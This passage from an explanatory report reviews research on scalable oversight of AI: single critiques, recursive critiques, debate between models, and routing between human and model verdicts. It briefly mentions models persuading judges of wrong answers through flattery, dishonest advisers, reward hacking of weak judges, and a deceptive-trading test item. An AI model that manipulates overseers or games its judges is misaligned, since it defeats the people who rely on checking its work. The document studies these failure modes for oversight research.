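### When a critic helps

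A critic helps only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what it says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found experimental evidence for both conditions. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions that the first model had defended without a critic.

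The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 14 to 16 points under the main instructions. The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge also checked the solution much less often when it had a critique to read, and took the critic's opinion as evidence instead of testing it.

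The explanation is still a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, because it rests on only five pairs. In the experiment, removing the later exchange between the two models made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit of a full debate at a lower cost. The department could start with a single critique and add a longer exchange only when the engineer cannot resolve a point.

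### Judging a critique instead of the work

If even the critique is too hard for the engineer to check, one proposal is to have models criticise it as well. Suppose one model's critique is that the battery estimate is wrong because the trial used a smaller bus, and another model's reply is that the report corrects for size on page 18. The engineer then has to decide whether page 18 answers the objection, which is a much narrower question than whether the battery estimate is right.

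*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 people, all with bachelor's degrees. At the first level, a person compared two answers to a multiple-choice question. The second level added two critiques of those answers, and the third added two critiques of those critiques. At each level, the person chose an answer and could reject all the earlier conclusions.

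When people had written all the earlier material, accuracy rose at each level. On one set of school mathematics questions, people were right 66.3% of the time when they answered directly, 82.5% when they compared answers and 90.6% when they compared critiques. Part of this rise came from putting more work into each question. When the researchers used a similar amount of effort to collect several direct answers and took a majority vote, accuracy was 81.8%. On a Chinese reading test, a majority vote among critiques and the next level of criticism both reached 84.4%.

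The researchers then replaced the human-written answers and critiques with those of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B. They used harder mathematics questions and an English test for university students, on which the models did better than the participants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Model's first answers | Person compares answers | Person compares critiques | Person compares critiques of critiques |
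|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People usually did better with the models' material than either they or the models had done alone. The evidence that each further level helps is much weaker. The percentages are consistent with sets of 64 questions, so the rise from 53.1% to 56.3% would be two more correct answers, 36 instead of 34. In three of the four rows, accuracy fell at the last level. In the fourth row, people who compared the larger model's critiques were slightly less accurate than the model's first answers.

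The models were small even for early 2025, and the researchers removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. The model's answers to the remaining questions therefore varied, so a person had a good chance of seeing a correct answer next to a wrong one. Comparing answers gives no such clue when they share an error. In a separate test with models as judges, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer in only 1.1% of cases when both answers were wrong.

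All these questions also had answer keys, which let the researchers measure accuracy, and the multiple-choice format gave every judge a short list that contained the right answer. The bus report as a whole has neither an answer key nor such a list. Extra levels are also unlikely to reveal an error that every critique leaves out, so the engineer should be able to go back to the battery data at any level.

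### Two models argue before a person

Debate adds an opponent with a reason to look for faults. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They hoped that it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie, so that the best way to win would be to tell the truth. A debate about the bus report could work as follows:

1. The department chooses a question with two opposing answers, such as whether the cited trial shows that the buses can run route 12 all day at −10°C.
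2. It assigns one answer to each of two equally capable models.
3. Both models write opening arguments at the same time and quote their evidence. A program checks that the quotations are genuine.
4. Each model reads the other's argument and replies, usually for two or three rounds. The engineer may ask questions.
5. The engineer chooses an answer and records how confident they are.

The choice of question matters because the debaters must take opposite sides. If the buses can run the route all day with a light load but not when full, "yes" and "no" are both misleading. The engineer should be able to say so instead of declaring a winner.

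Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters, mostly from a university debating team, argued about science-fiction stories that only they could read. They could show the judge short quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated this design with AI debaters and 21 trained human judges.

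Two later studies used topics on which people already had beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft.

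The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent. In the last two rows, the final column shows how accurate each group was beforehand.

| Subject and debaters | After debate | After one adviser | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, people (2023) | 84 | 74 | About 50 |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 (2023) | 78 | 80 | About 50 |
| Hidden story, GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o (2025) | 70.1 | 60.0 | 63.2 (debate), 61.4 (adviser) |
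| Science and technology, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 57.6 | 48.8 | 41.3 (debate), 51.3 (adviser) |

In four of the five rows, judges did about ten points better after a debate than after hearing one adviser. GPT-4 was the exception in 2023, partly because it debated poorly, often repeating quotations and seldom answering its opponent's points. As a lone adviser, it was so bad at defending wrong answers that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time.

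In the COVID-19 experiment, some of debate's benefit came from leading fewer people to abandon correct judgments. Among people with mainstream views, a single adviser turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, while a debate did so in 8.6%. An opponent can protect a judge from a misleading argument even without teaching the judge anything new. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

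The newest result is less impressive than the paper's title suggests. Accuracy rose by 16 points after debate, but it started below chance and reached only 57.6% on questions with two possible answers. The percentages imply groups of about 90 people for debate and 80 for the adviser, so the nine-point gap between their final results could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

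### Information the judge lacks

The gains were large with hidden stories because the debaters could show the judge evidence that the judge had no other way to see. Michael and colleagues found that human debates revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, yet this was usually enough. When a lone adviser misled a judge, the most common reason, in 52% of cases, was that the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to draw out the key evidence, which an opponent could supply in a debate.

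Debate helps less reliably when the judge already has the same information as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with letting a weaker model answer directly. Debate was better on reading questions where only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed on other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Carro and colleagues also found mixed results for model judges, which probably already had many of the relevant facts. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

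This suggests using debate for the parts of the bus report where the evidence is long and the deciding passage is short. An official who has not read the sixty sources could learn a lot from a debate between two models that have read them. Debating whether the cost table adds up would waste time, because the official can check that with a spreadsheet.

The evidence must also be genuine. In their experiment, Khan and colleagues used a program to mark quotations that matched the story, and told judges to trust only those. They note that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. Even genuine quotations can mislead if a debater leaves out the next sentence, so the opponent needs access to the same sources and a chance to reply. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round,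 before either side could respond.

### Persuasion and the wish to agree

In tests with model judges, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate when they advised alone, without an opponent.

It is unclear how far this advantage for the truth extends beyond debates with verified quotations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed puzzles about science, logic and probability with a model that argued for an assigned answer. The model was generally no more persuasive when its assigned answer was correct, except when people were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with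 successful persuasion.

People learned to distrust a consistently wrong model only if they got feedback on its answers. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Judges of the bus report will rarely get such feedback, so if an official comes to trust a model more over months of use, that is weak evidence that the model deserves it. But these conversations had no opponent, and one might have exposed some of the bad arguments.

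Judges may also favour an answer because they know it came from a usually reliable model. In their AAAI paper *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple ways to help judges in this situation. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Some also read a short argument for each answer, a kind of debate that Jain and colleagues included in their fact-checking study too. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who only chatted with it 69%, and people who also read the arguments 73%. Even with the arguments, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

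In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 also gave half of them questions meant to help them check its answer. The freelancers who got this help were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so it made no clear difference.

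In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right one. GPT-4 had written both the answers and the guidance, so it may have lacked the knowledge to expose its own mistakes. This fits Elasky and colleagues' condition that a critic must know more than the judge.

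Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on Bowman and colleagues' earlier finding that people with an unreliable chatbot did better than either alone. On the factual questions in that study, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot, and those who exchanged none did best. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy raises accuracy without anyone detecting an error, and it becomes less useful as the model improves. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that people did this.

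None of these experiments tested a debate over several rounds, but they show that a new procedure should have to beat simply accepting the model's answer. Consultancy in which the adviser is wrong half the time is an easier standard, because real models are usually right more often than that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using any such procedure had done better than people helped by a leading model that was free to argue for its own answer.

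Debate can also be used during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that adding a critic made a model less likely to learn to exploit the mistakes of a weaker model acting as judge.

### When the dispute is about values

All these experiments counted a judge as right or wrong. The choice between cleaner air near schools and higher fares has no right answer, and Zhang and colleagues exclude statements like this from their analysis. A debate can still help with the facts the choice depends on. One model might claim that converting half the fleet would add 5% to fares, and its opponent might show that this figure leaves out a government grant. They could also argue about how much pollution near the schools would fall.

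Debate can expose inconsistencies too. If a councillor rejects a 5% fare rise to pay for cleaner air but accepted the same rise last year to pay for new seats, a debater can ask what the difference is. The councillor may have a good answer, such as a change in household incomes. If not, the debate has exposed an inconsistency, which is useful to know even though it doesn't show which policy is right.

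If the two sides agree on the costs and the pollution figures but the councillors still disagree, another round of debate might change some votes, but this would not show that those councillors had moved closer to the truth. The vote records what they prefer after hearing the arguments. The department should report the agreed facts separately from the remaining choice, so that readers do not mistake a 6–5 vote for a factual finding about buses.

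Persuasion is also harder to guard against here, because nobody can check a preference against a source. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters might lead a judge to accept a framing of the question that works against the judge's own interests. For example, a debater could present the issue as only one of children's health and never mention passengers who can barely afford the fare. Carro and colleagues found earlier that, on subjective questions, AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued in line with their own beliefs. So if both debaters are copies of one model, the side that model favours may have an advantage.

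The council can reduce this risk by having each councillor write down, before the debate, what matters most to them and how large a fare rise they would accept. Anyone who changes their answer afterwards should say why. If the reason is "I didn't know about the grant", the others can check that fact. If it is "The second speaker made me see it differently", the councillor may be just as sincere, but the council could repeat the debate with the models' sides swapped and the fares discussed first before relying on that reason.

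## Combining human and model verdicts on the same items

Suppose the transport engineer and a model separately check 100 claims in the bus report to see whether the cited sources support them, and they disagree on 30. The department could always use the engineer's verdict, always use the model's, or choose between them claim by claim. Choosing claim by claim is called *routing*, and the rule for choosing is a *router*. Routing can produce *complementarity*, in which people and models together judge better than either does alone. For that to happen, the engineer and the model must make different mistakes, and the department must have some way of telling which one is mistaken.

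### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

Imagine that someone later establishes the right answer for all 100 claims and counts the outcomes.

| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 60 | 20 |
| **Model wrong** | 10 | 10 |

The model is right on 80 of the 100 claims and the engineer on 70. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of items on which only the person is right the *opportunity*, here 10%. The share on which only the model is right is the *risk*, here 20%, because the department would lose those right answers if it used the engineer's verdicts instead. A perfect router, which would pick a right verdict whenever either judge had one, would miss only the 10 claims that both judges got wrong. Its score of 90% is the *ceiling* for this pair.

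The gain over the better judge follows from three sums:

- Model's accuracy = both right + risk
- Person's accuracy = both right + opportunity
- Ceiling = both right + opportunity + risk

Subtracting the first line from the third shows that a perfect router beats the model by the opportunity. Subtracting the second shows that it beats the person by the risk. If the model is the better judge, the risk must be larger than the opportunity, so the gain over the model is the smaller of the two numbers. If the person is better, the opportunity is larger and the gain over the person is the risk, which is again the smaller number. In either case:

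Gain over the better judge = min(opportunity, risk)

Shi and colleagues measured these quantities on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of them, and the votes of three-person groups were right on 62.5%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only the model on 15.5%. The ceiling is therefore 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%, and the possible gain is 12.7 points.

Even a much weaker judge can correct some of a stronger judge's mistakes. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of specially trained models and a majority vote of experts judged 89 pitches for management research. The models were right on 56 and the experts on 37, but the models got 13 of those 37 wrong. Choosing the correct verdict whenever either side had it would have raised accuracy from the models' 62.9% to 77.5%.

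Real routers do worse than this because they also replace some right answers with wrong ones. If the department switched 12 of the model's verdicts to the engineer's, correcting 7 errors but introducing 5 new ones, accuracy would rise by 2 points.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

In Shi and colleagues' data, the people and the model were both wrong on 22% of questions. If their mistakes had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 13% (37.5% of 34.7%, their two error rates). The extra overlap reduced the share of questions that the more accurate of the two got wrong and the other got right from almost 22% to about 13%. Some overlap is expected because some questions are hard for everyone.

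Two models' errors usually overlap more than a model's and a person's do. On Shi and colleagues' held-out test questions, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. Between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.60. Pairing people with a model gave a ceiling of 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model, while pairing the two models gave 74.9%. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

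In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) found a larger difference when they asked 136 people and four models to tell real photographs of damaged goods, receipts and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. Correlations between models ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, while correlations between people and any one model ranged from 0.26 to 0.34. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Four independent judges with the same average accuracy would all have missed about 10%.

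Part of that gap arises because the models were all strongly biased against answering "fake". None of them ever called a real photograph fake, and a different instruction or threshold might have reduced the overlap. The human results also rest on fewer than three judgments per photograph on average, and such noisy data tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is. But a medical comparison points the same way. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that a 2025 study of 2,133 written cases found that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors did from each other.

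Human verdicts add less to a model's on some kinds of question, such as forecasts. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were strongly correlated on forecasting questions. Instructing a model to argue against the human view, or to use different information, did not reliably change this. So the engineer and the model may well both be wrong about the bus report's prediction of the price of electricity in 2035.

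Errors can also become more alike once judges see each other's work. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a model gave a diagnosis either before or after a clinician did. In a sample of 58 cases, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first.

Amoei and colleagues propose that before a hospital adopts a model, it count how often only the clinician, only the model, both, or neither is wrong on its own cases. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8.0%, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, so the overlap is 2.1 times what chance would produce. The hospital would reject the model under their example limit of 1.2 times.

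That limit seems too strict as a test of whether the pair is useful. In the same example, the model is right 92.5% of the time, and a perfect router would raise that to 98.5%. The limit is also very hard to meet. The researchers calculate that even a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Their separate, tighter limit for errors that could seriously harm a patient makes more sense, because no router can fix an error that both judges make.

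### Sending the doubtful items to people

The clearest success so far comes from a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, which used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the reference answer.

The model judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common verdict as the model's answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences.

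For comparison, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without the model's help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, which is still below the model's score.)

The router was a single threshold. If more than 62% of the model's runs agreed, the model's verdict stood. Otherwise the people's vote replaced it, which happened for 280 sentences. On those, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. The combined score can be rebuilt in four steps:

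1. The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, or about 1,682.
2. It was right on 60.5% of the 280 doubtful ones, or about 169. That leaves about 1,513 right answers among the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident.
3. The people were right on 71.3% of the 280, or about 200.
4. Together that makes 1,713 right answers out of 1,918, or 89.3%.

The total improvement was about 30 sentences, or 1.6 points. It depended on the model being more accurate when it was more confident: it was right on 92% of the high-confidence sentences and only 60.5% of the low-confidence ones. It also depended on people's accuracy falling much less than the model's on the low-confidence sentences.

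The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so 89.3% is probably a little too high. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky choice.

### What people see before they judge

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could help people with the doubtful sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's work. The table shows individuals' average accuracy, in percent, on the 280 sentences.

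| What people saw | All 280 | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | About 45 |

The last figure is not in the paper but can be calculated from the other two in its row. Seeing the reasoning and verdicts helped people a great deal when the model was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. This over-reliance also appeared when people saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller harmful effect that could have been due to chance.

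Evidence, in the form of selected quotations, was the only kind of help that raised accuracy when the model was right without lowering it when the model was wrong. Quotations can be useful even if the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, and neither did a short form of debate with two opposing sets of arguments.

The best display depends on which items people receive. Based on the figures in the table, the fuller display would beat showing the evidence alone only on sentences where the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time. But the model alone would be about as accurate on those sentences as the people it was helping, so there would be little reason to ask people to judge them.

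Other studies also suggest that people need help telling good advice from bad, and that a general warning to trust the model less would not be enough. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected the model's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. Changing the form of the advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues that fits the pattern in the table, in which explanations can make people rely more on a model and sources can help them reject its wrong answers.

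Paying people to be accurate has given mixed results. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but the bonus did not reduce over-reliance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying for accuracy made people more likely to override advice, which improved their accuracy. But people who saw advice remained less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. If the department wants honest "cannot tell" answers, it should collect them before anyone sees the model's verdict.

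### Why the benefit of evidence disappeared

To combine the two methods, Jain and colleagues had 264 people check the doubtful sentences with evidence and took the majority vote on each. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or about 237. Using 237 instead of 200 in the calculation above gives about 1,750 right answers, which matches the reported 91.3% to within rounding.

Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice rather than evidence. This round was open to people who had taken part before, and practice mattered a lot. In a later round, more experienced people working without help brought the combined score to 90.3%, so perhaps half of the two-point rise came from practice.

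In that later round, evidence no longer made a clear difference. Individuals without help were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% and slightly better than the 73.3% the less experienced people had achieved with evidence. Most likely, people had learned to find for themselves the kind of evidence the model used to supply. The model had not improved, so its evidence added less.

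The model's verdicts could still mislead people. Those who saw its full output, including its confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw none of it. The researchers did not test the explanation directly, and the people who kept coming back may have been more capable to begin with. Even so, a department that tests a form of assistance on new staff should test it again a few months later.

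### A larger test with a less encouraging result

Shi and colleagues tested whether such gains extend to the kinds of judgment people make when they supervise AI systems. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions ask whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive, some ask whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and others concern bias, reasoning or facts about different cultures.

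The study tested two forms of assistance. In one, the person saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each but not Sonnet's confidence in them. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But the set of questions people got right changed a lot.

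| Accuracy of the people's vote | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Where Sonnet was wrong (list of answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Where Gemini was wrong (smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On questions that the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the list and 11.5 points with the smaller questions. Their verdicts had become more like the models', which left less to gain from combining the two. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of questions. People got 36.7% of those right without assistance and 20.6% with it, so the opportunity fell from 12.7 points to 7.1 points. The ceiling, which is the accuracy a perfect router would reach, fell from 78.0% to 72.4%.

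The researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the change in accuracy. But accuracy fell on questions the model got wrong and rose on questions it got right, which is what over-reliance would produce. A less capable group would probably have done worse on both.

In one question, for example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, and its report to its manager listed the tips among the information it had used. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three people who worked alone agreed. Three others saw the list of answers, which included arguments for both sides, and all three called the report deceptive, though on average they were less confident.

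People often missed the right answer even when it was on the list. In the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have persuaded them, or that answer may have looked more plausible to people too.

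Dividing questions into parts also left people with less to do than the researchers intended. On the cultural questions, Gemini answered 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its work.

### Routing across 260 configurations

Shi and colleagues also tested rules for choosing between the collected verdicts. The simplest used the verdict of whichever judge was more confident. Another used the people's vote when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third estimated how likely each judge was to be right from both confidence scores. They set the thresholds on one group of questions and measured the results on another, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing.

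Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single judge. This comparison is demanding because nobody would know which judge was better on each dataset without an answer key. When the researchers pooled all the test questions, the simplest rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, a gain of 0.9 points compared with about 12 for a perfect router.

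Many of the missed corrections were on questions where the model was confidently wrong. On dangerous instructions to the household robot, the router missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet's answers were unanimous and the router kept the model's verdict when both judges were equally confident. People were especially useful on these instructions. Among the most clearly specified tasks, they correctly refused 48 dangerous ones that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have accepted.

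### Why the studies disagree

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an intermediate study, helps to explain the difference. It tested routing on questions about specialist knowledge, long texts, reasoning and deception. The table compares the three studies. It uses results for unassisted people and, for the last two studies, only the questions set aside for testing.

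| Study's task | Model alone | People's vote | Routed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (Jain) | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Mixed questions (Xu) | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Safety questions (Shi) | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% |

The gain of 0.4 points in the middle row is too small to distinguish from zero. The opportunity in that row was only 8.9%, and the router used the model's verdict for at least 93% of questions.

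The results differ partly because the confidence scores differ in quality. Routing needs scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibrated scores don't always do this. Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, the model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't show which answers to check.

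Jain and colleagues had such scores. In Shi and colleagues' study, a randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The same measure for the level of agreement among the people was 64%. Adjusting the scores to be better calibrated did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating them. In the photograph study, GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it gave 7.

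The mix of tasks matters too, because a model's low confidence is a reason to ask a person only if the person is likely to do better. With the factual sentences, people could still look things up when the model's confidence was low. But on the questions where Xu and colleagues' model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people only 28.4%, so sending all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

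Even within one study, when a model's answers to a question vary, people may be right more often on one task and the model on another. When Sonnet's five attempts at a cultural question were split and it disagreed with people, people were right in 33 cases and Sonnet in 17. On a set of reasoning puzzles, people were right in 11 cases and Sonnet in 17. Shi and colleagues also gave a model written rules about which questions suit people, based on patterns that Xu and colleagues had found. This did no better than using the model alone, so such patterns may not transfer from one kind of task to another.

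The forms of assistance also differed. Neither Xu nor Shi and colleagues tested the form that worked for Jain and colleagues, evidence without a proposed answer. Their lists of answers and prefilled smaller questions were closer to the displays that had caused over-reliance. The two assistants in Shi and colleagues' study also could not search the web. On one set of factual questions where a search would have helped, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 points when they saw the list of answers. The study is therefore good evidence against those two designs, but it provides little evidence about showing people well-chosen sources.

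All three studies used members of the public and models weaker than today's best. A stronger model leaves fewer errors for people to correct, while specialists may correct more of them. The department's figures could therefore be quite different, especially if its human judge is an engineer who knows the depot.

### Practical choices for the department

As with critiques, the engineer should record a verdict before seeing the model's, and the model should answer before it receives the engineer's. In the *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) experiment, people also rated their confidence before and after seeing the model's advice. A change in confidence can reveal the advice's influence even when the answer stays the same.

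Evidence is mixed on whether judging first improves people's final answers. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced over-reliance, though they did not test it themselves. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which teaching medical students a related technique for questioning their first impressions did not reduce diagnostic errors. But judging first at least keeps the engineer's original verdict, which the department can return to if the model's advice turns out to be wrong.

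If the engineer wants help, the model should supply sources and quotations first, and give its verdict only after the engineer has answered. This takes longer. In Jain and colleagues' study, every form of assistance slowed people down, and evidence slowed them more than most other forms. Training people to be careful is not a good substitute for withholding the verdict. Amoei and colleagues report a trial in which physicians who had received 20 hours of instruction about AI still lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy when the model's recommendations were wrong.

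The engineer should also check some of the model's confident verdicts. Suppose the model judges 300 claims and is unsure about 40. The department could give the engineer those 40 and a random 30 of the other 260, mixed together and without showing the model's confidence. If the engineer finds no errors in those 30, as many as 10% of the confident verdicts, or 26 claims, could still be wrong, so the engineer should check any claim that could strand passengers, however confident the model is. If the engineer finds three or four errors, the department will know that the model's confidence is a poor guide.

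When a person's and a model's first verdicts differ, Amoei and colleagues recommend sending the case to a second person who works independently, instead of always deferring to the model or to the first person. For the bus report, the second person should open the source and write down which passage decides the case.

If the department compares two arrangements, it should use the same number of votes per question in each. Shi and colleagues found that leftover ratings had given their unassisted group about seven votes per question on one dataset, while the assisted groups had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the assistance had wrongly appeared harmful. The researchers removed the extra ratings before the final analysis.

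### What an answer key made visible

Both main studies needed answer keys to measure these effects. Jain and colleagues used the trained fact-checkers' labels to choose the threshold and to find that people were better on the doubtful sentences. Shi and colleagues used their key to find that people were correcting fewer of the models' errors. Without it, they would have seen only that people and models agreed more often after assistance, and could easily have mistaken that for an improvement.

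The department has no such key for most of the bus report, and it is uncertain whether results from questions with known answers carry over to it. The four outcomes do not apply to the choice between cleaner air and lower fares.

For factual claims, though, the department can still calculate the most that routing could gain. The judges must disagree whenever only one of them is right, so the opportunity and the risk together cannot exceed the share of claims on which they disagree, and the smaller of the two cannot exceed half that share. If the engineer and the model disagreed on 30 of 100 claims, a perfect router could gain at most 15 points over the better judge. If they disagreed on only 4, it could gain at most 2, and the department would do better to spend its time looking for mistakes that both had made.

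## Estimating reliability when no answer key exists

The department has no answer key for counting its judges' mistakes, but it can measure how often they agree. Suppose the engineer and a model each mark the same 100 claims in the bus report "good" or "bad", and their verdicts match on 80.

| | Engineer: good | Engineer: bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: good** | 70 | 10 |
| **Model: bad** | 10 | 10 |

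Agreement of 80% sounds high, but both judges mark most claims good, so they would often agree even if neither had read the report. If each marked 80% of claims good at random, both would choose "good" on 64% of claims (0.8 × 0.8) and "bad" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). That makes 68% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the judges get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

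A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the two judges had each marked half the claims good and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. So the department shouldn't compare the kappa for a mostly sound report with the kappa for one that is half wrong.

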